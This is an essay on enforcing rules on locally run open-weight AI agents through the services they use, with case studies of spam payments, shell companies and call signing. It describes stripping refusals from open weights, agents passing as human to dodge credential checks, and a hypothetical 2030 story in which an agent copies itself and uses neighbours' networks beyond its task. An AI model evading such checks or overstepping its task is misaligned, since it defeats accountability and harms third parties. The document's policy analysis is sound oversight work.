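# Enforcing Rules on Open-Weight AI Agents Through the Services They Deal With

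## The argument for enforcing rules through the services agents deal with

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters, the billions of numbers produced by training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. The developer usually keeps the training data and code private. Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. A closed model such as Claude stays on its owner's servers, and everyone else uses it over the internet.

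An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, websites or other services. For example, it might compare flights, buy a ticket and email the itinerary. Many users get their agents from a deployer, a company that runs a model for its users. A local agent's model instead runs on hardware that the user owns or rents, and no company in between can watch or stop it. Users can have ordinary reasons to want this. The newsletter explainer *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* mentions keeping private data off outside servers and not depending on a provider that can change its prices or retire a model at 60 days' notice.

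Most ways of holding agents to rules rely on the company that runs the model for the user. If someone uses a local agent to commit fraud, there is no such company to notice and switch it off. Under one proposed remedy, websites, payment firms, telephone companies and cloud hosts would refuse to serve an agent unless it presents a credential. A credential is a claim about the agent or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) that the service can verify, usually by a digital signature. The party that receives an agent's request is its counterparty, and a counterparty that can refuse service is a gatekeeper.

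### Safeguards that stay behind with the developer

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with fraud, malware and the like. A deployer can do more, because every input and output of the agents it runs passes through its own systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the deployer can flag a suspicious action while it happens, hold it until the user confirms, keep logs for an investigator and shut the agent down. It can also ban the customer.

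None of these measures works against a user who holds the weights. That user can remove the model's trained refusals with more training. Adapting a general-purpose model to a special task takes hours on a single high-end graphics processor, according to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Developers can't monitor traffic that never reaches them, and they have no account to ban. They also can't recall the model, since anyone may have a copy. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, as describing "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

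How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are, and they are not far behind closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, gives an October 2025 estimate of around three months. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, used a different measure in September 2026 and found a gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

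Open models may be more than four months behind. The LessWrong forum analysis *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open models may have inflated the gap on the private ones. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten in its earlier tests, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

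The best open models are also too big for most people to run. Mozilla's 4.4-month figure compares models running in data centres. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, as Tom's Hardware notes, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scores 23 below. Still, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. So if today's best closed model can do a task under supervision, a well-equipped user will probably be able to hand it to an unsupervised agent some months from now, with home users following later.

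*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) offers the reassurance that deployers probably account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. For any fixed level of capability, that reason will stop applying when open-weight models reach that level.

### Moving the check to the counterparty

An agent that defrauds people has to reach them and then collect the money, and both steps usually go through someone else's service. Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has built on this in three papers with varying co-authors. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) state most plainly, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, that restricting an agent's interactions restricts the harm it can do. *Visibility into AI Agents* applies this premise to agents that users run themselves, and calls the providers of tools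 and services "distributed enforcement mechanisms".

The most detailed version comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that each running instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, should carry an ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier and whatever else a counterparty might need to know, such as the deployer's name, a safety certificate or a record of past incidents. It would have to resist tampering in transit, forgery in someone else's name, and theft for use on a different agent.

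Chan and colleagues argue that services can give the owners of AI agents a reason to obtain IDs for them. A service could write a special interface for AI systems and admit only those with an ID. They acknowledge that anyone could write another interface that skips the ID, so they move the requirement to the service itself. The service would give slower or more limited access to a client that shows no ID and fails a test for humans, such as a CAPTCHA. This check applies wherever the model runs, so the owner of a local agent who wants full access has the same reason to obtain an ID as the customer of a large AI company.

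Their precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted and authenticated form of web traffic. It gradually became the norm without central enforcement, after browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked a valid certificate. This gives some reason to expect that honest users would adopt IDs for their agents, but less reason to expect it of scammers. A shop wants visitors to know that its website is genuine, while a scammer gains nothing from being identified. Detection is also harder for agents, because a browser can always tell when a certificate is missing, but a service may mistake an agent without an ID for an ordinary person using a web browser.

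*IDs for AI Systems* describes a scenario in which a user starts an agent and tells it to run telephone scams. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with several different deployers, and each of them places calls through a telephone service. The service receives each sub-agent's ID, which names the deployer and links back to the original agent, and stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the telephone company informs the police, who go to the deployers, with a warrant if they need one, and follow the links to the original agent and the user who started it.

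Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit from this. Police can already ask internet providers to trace IP addresses, so on a conservative reading the IDs would only save investigators time. The IDs also wouldn't help if the scammer chooses deployers that don't issue them, or runs the agents himself. Chan and colleagues reply briefly that the telephone service could require an ID before it provides access.

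That sentence depends on the telephone company knowing that it is dealing with an agent. Someone who opens a line as a human customer and plays a synthetic voice into it never faces the requirement. In the original story, the trail also runs through the deployers' logs, but a self-run agent has no deployer to keep logs or vouch for its ID. Its credential must therefore lead more directly to a person, so a registry, a body that records which principal stands behind which credential, must have established who that person is.

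The paper leaves the practical details of IDs for self-run agents to future work, and warns that without an easy way to get one, users "could be locked out of services or be forced to use a deployer". It suggests Let's Encrypt as a model, a non-profit that issues website certificates free and automatically. This would suit hobbyists, but a Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web domain, not who they are, and a scammer could get an equally easy credential just as quickly. Making compliance easier for honest owners of local agents therefore makes the credential weaker evidence, unless the issuer also checks identities.

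In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues call for "limited experimentation", mainly where agents move money or contact people, and say that instances without IDs should still have access to services, perhaps at a limited rate. The reply in the scam-call scenario is stricter. A rate limit would hurt a fraud that depends on thousands of calls a day, but it would do little against one that needs a single convincing call to an accounts department.

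They are also cautious for reasons other than feasibility. IDs can expose what a user does across many services. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that if useful services admit only agents from certified deployers, people will face strong pressure to use those deployers, even ones that log far too much or whose agents work badly in the user's language.

### Four conditions

A gatekeeper can stop a harmful local agent only if the agent's activity passes through the gatekeeper, the gatekeeper requires a credential, it recognises an agent that shows none, and the agent cannot get a valid credential through fraud or by borrowing one.

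The papers by Chan and his co-authors raise doubts about most of them. On whether services will demand IDs, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a service which also deals with ordinary software will struggle to require them, because ordinary software has none. On whether services can recognize agents, *Visibility into AI Agents* concedes that an agent can skip the special interface and operate a service the way a human would. Chan and his co-authors hoped that users would prefer the special interfaces anyway, for convenience. That hope depended on agents being clumsy with web pages, as they were in 2024, and by 2025 Chan and colleagues were warning that this might soon change. On fraud and lending, Chan and colleagues mention fake and stolen identity documents, and *IDs for AI Systems* compares a lent ID to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. The lender risks lasting damage to the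 ID's reputation, which may make some people hesitate, but nobody can easily track what changes hands afterwards.

All four conditions must hold, so their shares multiply. The table shows the arithmetic for 1,000 attempts at some kind of fraud by local agents, and all its numbers are invented.

| Condition | Invented share | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| The activity passes through a gatekeeper | 0.6 | 600 |
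| The gatekeeper demands a credential | 0.5 | 300 |
| It recognises an agent that shows none | 0.4 | 120 |
| The agent cannot get a valid credential by fraud or loan | 0.7 | 84 |

The product, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, is 0.084, so gatekeepers stop only about 8 percent of the attempts even though each share is at least 40 percent. On these rough numbers, better signatures are the wrong problem to work on. Credentials that nobody could fake or borrow would raise the last share to 1 but the total only to 12 percent, while perfect recognition of agents would raise the total to 21 percent.

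Multiplying the shares is valid only if each is measured over the attempts that remain after the previous step. Shares measured separately over all activity can mislead, because the conditions are not independent. A bank that demands credentials, for example, probably also spends more on spotting agents than a small web forum does, which raises the share of attempts stopped. Criminals also differ in skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the 1,000 attempts come from amateurs, whose agents a gatekeeper recognises 70 percent of the time and who can never get a credential. The other half come from professionals, whose agents it recognises 10 percent of the time and who fail to get a credential 40 percent of the time. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.7, but gatekeepers now stop 111 attempts instead of 84, including 105 of the amateurs' 500 attempts and only 6 of the professionals'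 500. If the professionals also do most of the damage, the share of attempts stopped is a very poor measure of the harm prevented.

Displacement, the move of refused activity to services that do not check, lowers the result. If half of the 84 refused attempts succeed somewhere else, the true figure is 42, or about 4 percent. A scammer who knows which services check will also avoid them from the start, so the share of activity that faces a demand for credentials shrinks as more people learn which services to avoid. For payments, an obvious alternative is the stablecoin, a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Switching services may still take the scammer time, add fees and lose victims who give up halfway. The count also omits people whom the checks deterred from trying, which makes the result too low. Because the inputs are invented, there is no way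 to tell whether this error is larger than the one from ignoring displacement.

### Stopping an agent and tracing it

The product counts only refusals, but a credential can also help with an agent that gets in, by recording who is answerable for it. Chan and colleagues call the link between an agent and a legal identity "identity binding" and compare it to a car's licence plate. A plate lets the police trace a speeding car to its owner afterwards, though it does not prevent the speeding, and other drivers never need to learn the owner's name. An intermediary could hold the identity behind an agent's credential and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers share information about their customers in a criminal investigation.

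The credential scheme can help trace some of the agents it fails to stop. In the table, gatekeepers recognise 120 agents and stop 84. The other 36 get through by producing a credential, and each credential gives investigators a name. If the agent's owner borrowed the credential, the name is the lender's, and the lender can be made to say who borrowed it. If the owner stole it, the name belongs to another victim, and *IDs for AI Systems* warns that people who depend too heavily on IDs could end up accusing the innocent. The 180 agents that passed as human leave whatever traces a human customer would, and the credential scheme adds no others.

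Tracing requires less of the gatekeeper, which can keep a record and let the agent proceed. It therefore fits the advice that agents without IDs should keep some access. Chan and colleagues suggest a version with no refusals. When a court decides how far the user of a self-run agent is liable for harm, it would consider whether the user had followed the identification rules. This would give a business or a careful hobbyist a good reason to comply, but it depends on the court being able to find the user and on the user having something to lose. Neither may be true of a telephone scammer abroad with a borrowed ID.

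## Earlier tests: spam pharmacies, shell companies and caller authentication

Banks, incorporation firms and telephone carriers have all served as gatekeepers against people the police could not easily reach. None of these cases involved AI, but researchers measured how well each gatekeeper worked in practice, whereas the argument for checking agents has so far relied on invented percentages.

### Cutting spam merchants off from card payments

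Around 2010, much email spam advertised cheap Viagra, replica watches and pirated software. Most of the spammers who sent it were advertisers working on commission for affiliate programmes. These businesses ran the online shops, took payments, arranged shipping and paid the spammer 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, followed one spam message to a shop called Pharmacy Express. A Russian registrar supplied the web address, computers in China and Brazil ran the site, the checkout page came from Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later. The researchers wanted to know which of these services would be hardest for the business to replace.

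They collected nearly a billion spam-advertised web addresses between August and October 2010 and matched the shops behind them to 45 affiliate programmes. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 passed authorisation. Their card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified the acquiring bank, the bank that takes card payments for a merchant. The 76 purchases led to only 13 banks (the paper's table lists 14). Three of them handled payment for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods, and Azerigazbank in Baku alone accounted for over 60 percent.

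Those percentages weight each programme by how much spam advertised it, so a programme that spammed heavily and sold little counts for too much. They are also calculated as if all of a programme's shops used the same bank, though repeat purchases turned up only two exceptions. Neither problem seems big enough to account for the concentration in three banks.

Other parts of the business were also concentrated, but they were easier to replace than merchant accounts. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar. A thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. Levchenko and colleagues could not find even a specialist middleman who would open a new merchant account in under five days. They kept placing orders for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks, but only one of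 those banks was new to the researchers.

Few banks wanted this business because the acquiring bank pays when a customer disputes a charge and the merchant has disappeared. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reported that the banks and middlemen that did accept such merchants charged high fees and commonly held back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months as security.

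By then the card networks had begun to act. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, required banks that signed up new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital, and increased its fines. Brand owners also got a quicker way to complain, by buying a counterfeit of their own product and reporting the sale. The card network would then trace the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant. A bank that kept breaking the rules could ultimately lose the right to offer merchant accounts.

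McCoy and colleagues placed 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 counterfeit-software programmes over about two years, and 429 went through. They also obtained the dates and targets of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account stopped appearing in their data within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

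| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No later purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

The result for the pharmacies is weaker than the paper's general tone suggests. Complaints drove them to other banks, but they were no more likely to lose card payments altogether. Software sellers did lose card payments more often, but that finding rests on six accounts out of 16. Some purchases may also have failed only because the shop had spotted the researchers.

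The better evidence for a collapse in software sales comes from the sellers. In November 2011 one large software maker complained about all the counterfeit-software programmes and targeted each new account they opened. OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards a participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the company's persistence mattered most, because even a bank that specialised in risky merchants would not want a client whose every account would be reported.

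The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and complaints against it were less consistent. Changing banks was still expensive, because a programme that left one in a hurry could forfeit more than $1 million in held-back revenue. One pharmacy advertiser wrote in March 2012 that "fucking Visa is burning us with napalm".

Some merchants adapted by vetting their customers to keep undercover buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programmes began phoning people before processing their orders, two asked for scans of driving licences and payment cards, and one spam pharmacy began to demand a prescription. The checks also put off real customers. An advertiser for one of the programmes that asked for photo ID reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were now being completed.

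Two software programmes dropped the complaining company's products but went on selling counterfeits of other brands. They kept their banks, because only a brand's owner could bring a complaint about counterfeits of it. Pharmacies tried something similar, replacing Viagra with its generic equivalent.

Others disguised their payments. Every card payment carries a code for the merchant's type of business, and in 2010 roughly 10 percent of the pharmacy payments had the wrong one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, that share rose to almost half, and then to about 70 percent in the last two months of the study. The miscoded pharmacies appeared on customers' card records as grocers or cosmetics shops. One software programme ran its sales through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

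Some merchants also tried to replace cards with Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that the software sellers in particular had no success with these. Buyers were used to paying by card, and an earlier study found that cards had brought in over 95 percent of revenue at one large online pharmacy. Pressure on payments also seems to have worked beyond counterfeit goods. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that it could constrain services that knock websites offline for a fee.

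### Asking incorporation firms for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and own property. If nobody can trace it to the person in control, it is very useful for laundering money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, requires countries to ensure that the authorities can find that person, and over 180 countries have committed to its standards. Findley and colleagues point out that, in practice, compliance depends on the firms that sell shell companies, which are supposed to know their customers.

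To see whether they did, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 incorporation firms in 182 countries. They found the firms through Google searches because many countries keep no list. Each email asked the firm to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers randomly varied the rest. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other customers worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia (meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing). Some emails offered extra money for confidentiality, or mentioned the rules and the penalties for breaking them.

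Of the firms' replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and 22 percent asked for no documents at all. The other 52 percent of replies either asked for proper identification or refused the customer. The breakdown in a later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), implies that about 25 percent of replies asked for certified documents and 27 percent turned the customer down.

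Most emails got no reply. Silence could have been a polite way of refusing a suspicious customer, so the researchers wrote again to the firms that hadn't replied and asked only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that email too, so apparently they just don't answer such emails.

Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company with no documents. In their international sample, 8.4 percent of emails produced such an offer, which makes the count 12. A person could send 12 emails in an afternoon, and software that writes its own emails could do it much faster. At this rate, 12 emails to randomly chosen firms give a 65 percent chance of at least one such offer, and 25 emails give 89 percent. To keep the chance below 10 percent after 25 emails, no more than about one firm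 in 240 could be willing to sell without documents. This is a serious problem for any check with many interchangeable gatekeepers, because the customer can keep asking until one of them fails.

Some places came close to that standard. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without documents, and the count for tax havens as a whole was 25, against 8 for rich countries. Findley and colleagues say that several countries that regulate incorporation firms had near-perfect records. The United States does not license these firms, and 41.5 percent of the American firms that replied asked for no documents. So enforcement can still work with a large number of gatekeepers if someone inspects them. But a customer turned away in Jersey could go to a firm in Delaware instead, and a Delaware company would serve most purposes just as well.

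Telling the firms about the FATF standard made almost no difference, so they were not simply ignorant of the rules. The threat of FATF penalties had no statistically significant effect either. Mentioning the US tax authority to American firms cut offers that required no documents from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. But the share of firms that asked for certified documents stayed at about 0.4 percent and more firms stopped replying, so fear of the tax authority apparently led some to avoid the customer rather than check their documents.

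The providers were also bad at noticing risk. The supposed procurement consultant from a corrupt country got an anonymous offer about as easily as the Norwegian did, although the charity worker had to send more emails (18.5 on average, against 11.5). One provider told a customer with the terrorist-financing profile that it could set up the company anonymously "for an extra $25". When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of providers asking for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, though offers that required no documents did not become more common.

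Findley, Gullo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with just over 5,400 approaches. Many countries had tightened their laws since the first round, especially in 2012 and 2013. Yet offers that required no documents rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement. Findley and colleagues also compared the 2010 laws with the first round's results and found that jurisdictions with stricter laws had more compliant firms. They call the relationship relatively strong, though the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation.

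One of the decade's main reforms was the public register of company owners. Owners must by law declare themselves, but they don't have to prove that what they declare is true, and the British register lists a Mr Jesus Christ who lives in "Heaven". A registry of agent owners that didn't check declarations would presumably fill up with false entries too.

### Signing telephone calls

Of these cases, caller authentication is the most like a credential for agents, because a third party vouches for each call as it is made. It was introduced because callers could easily display a false number. Congress ordered a remedy in the TRACED Act of 2019, and carriers have been deploying it for roughly five years, according to the *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026), issued at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

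The remedy is a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. When a call begins, the caller's carrier attaches a digital signature to the message that sets it up. The signature covers the number shown to the recipient and one of three grades. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use that number. A B means the carrier knows the customer but has not confirmed their right to the number. A C means the carrier knows only where the call entered its network, which is often the case for calls from abroad. The recipient's carrier checks the signature against the first carrier's certificate and can then label the call, block it or put it through.

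In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, 30.1 percent of calls arrived with an A attestation, 3.3 percent with a B and 8.3 percent with a C, so only 41.7 percent arrived with any signature. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures cover calls that several hundred of its customers, all carriers, received from other carriers. They may not match the whole American network.

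Calls between the biggest carriers are signed much more often. TNS (2025), another supplier to the industry, reported that 84 percent of the traffic between the top seven carried a signature in the first half of 2025, compared with 21 percent where smaller carriers were involved. One reason is that many small carriers still use older circuits that can't carry a signature, so a call may start out signed and lose its signature on the way. The share of signed calls between the smaller carriers fell by nearly 25 percent in 2024, according to TNS (2025) in its report on that year.

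Robocallers, who use automatic diallers to make huge numbers of unwanted calls, have plenty of small carriers to choose from. TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* reported that the company's customers were receiving signed calls from 1,557 other carriers. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) found that the top seven carriers' share of unwanted robocalls had dropped from 8 to 2 percent in a year, and attributed the drop to call signing. The total number of robocalls may not have fallen, though, because the callers may have moved to other carriers, which already accounted for 92 percent of unwanted robocalls before the drop.

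Signed robocalls are common enough that TransNexus charts them by grade each month, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* described their level as mostly flat. A robocaller who rents a number in the ordinary way has a right to use it, so his carrier can honestly give his calls an A. Carriers can also assign grades carelessly or dishonestly. TNS concluded in its 2026 report that an A no longer gave much assurance that a call was legitimate.

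The 41.7 percent figure covers all calls, so it does not show what share of robocalls carry a valid signature. That share matters a great deal if carriers want to use signatures as a filter. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 calls are robocalls, and only two of those are signed. If 41.7 percent of all calls are signed, about 50 of the 90 honest calls are unsigned. A carrier that refused every unsigned call would block eight robocalls and about 50 honest calls, and no carrier could do that and keep its customers. If robocalls were signed as often as other calls, a missing signature would not help the carrier identify them.

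Services that ask for agent credentials will face the same difficulty. Most honest agents will have none at first, so services can't refuse agents without them, but users have little reason to get credentials until services require them. The telephone system still has this problem after a legal mandate and roughly five years of work.

For now, signatures serve mainly as evidence. The FCC (2026) says caller authentication helps trace calls back to their source and provides data for the software that carriers use to analyse calls. In April 2026 the FCC set out further changes in *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), which would require carriers to know more about the companies that pass calls to them and would raise the standards for vouching for a caller. The basic problem is that the carrier that signs a call vouches for its own paying customer. An acquiring bank does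 something similar for a merchant, but the bank automatically loses money when the merchant's customers dispute their charges. A carrier has no comparable loss when a scammer's victims complain, unless a regulator takes action against it.

### How far the cases carry over to agents

The case for gatekeepers is strongest for card payments, in large part because control over them is concentrated. Only a few of the world's thousands of banks would take spam merchants, and Visa could fine any of them. The incorporation firms had no equivalent of Visa above them. FATF sets standards for governments, and some governments did not license the firms. An agent's operator will sometimes need a gatekeeper that answers to a card network or a similar body. If the agent needs only a website that will accept its posts or sell it a domain, there may be thousands to choose from and nobody who can fine them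 all.

Offenders were also easier to recognize in the spam campaign. One test purchase of fake Viagra exposed the merchant's account, and closing the account cut off every customer who paid through it, so a brand owner didn't have to spot each sale. An agent that buys things or fills in forms is the customer rather than the merchant. The service has to judge each visitor separately, and catching one agent does little to stop the next. The method should still work where a local agent runs a shop or a subscription scam, because an investigator can pose as a customer and see where the money goes.

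The incorporation firms had an even simpler task. They could easily tell that an email was a request for a company, and they could check identity by asking for a scanned passport. Many firms still didn't ask. A service that has to decide whether a visitor is an agent before it can ask for a credential has another chance to fail, so the shell-company results probably overstate how well services would check agents.

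Banks had leverage over spam merchants because the merchants needed steady card revenue from thousands of strangers. Many people who misuse agents won't need this. Someone who uses an agent to harass a former partner has no revenue to cut off, and a fraudster who needs a single large transfer can abandon the account afterwards without losing any held-back revenue. Spam customers were also willing buyers, who could go to another shop if one asked them to pay by Western Union. A fraud victim who believes he is talking to his bank or his daughter may pay however he is told to. The failure of alternative payments in 2012 is therefore weak evidence that they would fail for today's scammers.

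Complaints against agents will also often lack someone to pursue them. A software maker had its own sales to protect and could get an account closed within weeks by spending a few tens of dollars on a test purchase. The victims of a local agent may each lose too little to investigate, or never learn that an agent was involved. Some other body would have to make the test purchases and go after each new account. Leaving this to whichever company has been hurt most could protect only that company, since the two programmes that dropped one brand carried on with the rest.

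Caller authentication would do little against the scam calls imagined in *IDs for AI Systems*. When a carrier signs a call, it confirms only that the caller has the right to use the number, so an agent calling from a line that the scammer rents in his own name can get an A, the highest attestation level.

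## Proposals to register agents and make services check

Two proposals from 2026 would have a registry vouch for the link between an AI agent and the person behind it, whereas telephone carriers vouch for a number. The proposals differ on whether businesses should have to check.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) would leave checks on agents to each business. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, where Leo Wu is a programme manager. They published their scheme in August after a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call for a law requiring agents to identify themselves and businesses to verify that identification.

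### A check that businesses can skip

Suppose a woman runs an open-weight model at home and wants it to order groceries and pay bills. Under the scheme of Hadfield and colleagues, she registers the agent, and the registry records her as its principal and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" that stands in for her name. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier, so her supermarket and her bank couldn't use it to match their records.

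The agent would also have a profile at a registry. The profile would list the model the agent uses, the tests that model has gone through, the agent's principal, what she has authorised it to do, and perhaps what it is trying to achieve.

When the agent orders groceries, the supermarket can ignore its identity, confirm that the identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A bank asked to move a large sum would probably want to see the authorisation and her name. If the agent harms someone, the victim can ask the registry to trace it. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through due process.

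The scheme builds on existing and proposed technical standards, so it could start without legislation. Businesses that could lose a lot in a bad transaction have a reason to join, but the scheme offers too little incentive to businesses that would lose customers by checking agents.

Separate identifiers also make it harder to share warnings. If the agent defrauds the supermarket, the supermarket can't alert the bank, because the bank knows the agent by another number. Only the registry can connect the two numbers, so it has to take complaints and cancel identifiers. If fees from the owners of agents fund the registry, it will be vouching for its own paying customers, as the telephone carriers do.

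Hadfield and colleagues want the system to keep track of agents that split, copy themselves or merge, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If an agent runs locally, the registry would depend on its owner to report these changes. But an investigator can find the owner without knowing how many copies there were, as long as every copy shows an identifier that leads to the owner.

### Companies run by agents

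Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. A user lets a Claude agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, brings in some small Qwen agents and consults other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's door, because the home network has been using nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

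One proposal for making someone answerable is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. The owners would have to disclose their ownership. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The agent in charge would hold a private key, a secret number used to produce signatures, and a national registry would store the matching public key, which others could use to check those signatures.

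The agent in charge can also give sub-agents tokens with narrower powers. One token might let its holder inspect network settings, and another might allow purchases up to $100. A shop checks the signature and the spending limit in a fraction of a second, and doesn't need to know how many agents took part.

The technology is less ready than Arbel and colleagues' comparison of the registry to website certificates suggests. Browsers check those certificates billions of times a day, but each check only has to verify one website. A shop may have to verify authority that has passed through several agents in turn. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and found no deployed standard for doing this.

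The tokens also wouldn't have prevented the trouble in the story. Arbel and colleagues would give the Qwen agents a token that lets them look at nearby routers and take notes, but a router that accepts its factory password doesn't check for a token.

An A-corp gives a victim a company to sue, but the company may have no money. Its owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they put into it, which for a scammer might be $100. Courts can sometimes make the owners of an abusive company pay anyway, if the owners can be found. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to attract users, and would accept stricter liability if experience shows a need for it.

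Finding them could be difficult because many American incorporation firms asked for no documents in the shell-company experiments. A-corp owners would have to disclose their names, unlike the owners of many American companies, but that only helps if somebody verifies the names.

Arbel and colleagues also want to give the agents themselves something to lose. An A-corp that pays damages has less money for whatever its agents are pursuing, so capable agents should try to avoid lawsuits. This depends on the agents needing the company's money. A local agent needs less of it if its owner has already paid for the computer it runs on.

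### Would a legal duty close the gaps?

Some businesses would ask for A-corp credentials even if no law required it, because a lender or supplier wants someone it can sue if a deal goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this wouldn't be enough. Some victims never deal with the agent, some agents lie, some businesses want anonymous customers, and others would rather not know.

Under their proposal, agents that take economically significant actions would have to present credentials, and businesses would have to verify them. A business that failed to do so might share liability for the harm, so a victim could claim damages from both the business and the A-corp.

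A duty to check does least for people harmed by an agent they never dealt with, because they had no chance to ask for a credential. Arbel and colleagues mention a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, a neighbour whose property a drone damages, and the victim of a deepfake. Compulsory registration could help after the harm if the car or drone carries a number that can be traced to its owner, but a deepfake made on someone's home computer has no such number unless its maker adds one.

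An action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. This works for contracts, because the other side can insist on a signature. But someone planning a harmful act would leave the signature off, and the victim would again have to look for a human to hold responsible.

The duty helps against agents that forge credentials, because an invented credential fails when the business checks its signature against the registry. Criminal penalties might deter some people from using stolen keys. But an agent can lie by claiming to be human. Arbel and colleagues promise that people acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent that passes as a person would face none either. Developers could train models to identify themselves honestly, but this wouldn't bind a local agent. As an example, Arbel and colleagues link to a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss from which users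 have removed most of the safeguards.

Some of the parties an agent deals with want anonymity themselves, such as money launderers, buyers of illegal goods and platforms that host AI-generated content without checking where it comes from. A drug buyer already risks prison, so a penalty for failing to check a credential adds little deterrence. A duty to check could change the behaviour of a platform with offices and a bank account in countries that enforce it, because the platform has more to lose.

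Agents could avoid the checks by moving to services in other countries. Arbel and colleagues think that if the major jurisdictions acted alone, others would have strong incentives to follow. The record of the FATF anti-money-laundering standards is not encouraging, since many incorporation firms ignored them even in countries that had accepted them.

The duty to check is best suited to businesses that could check but prefer not to. Today they can plead ignorance and avoid paying for the software and losing some customers. Joint liability makes ignorance expensive, but the liability may have to be very large to change what these businesses do.

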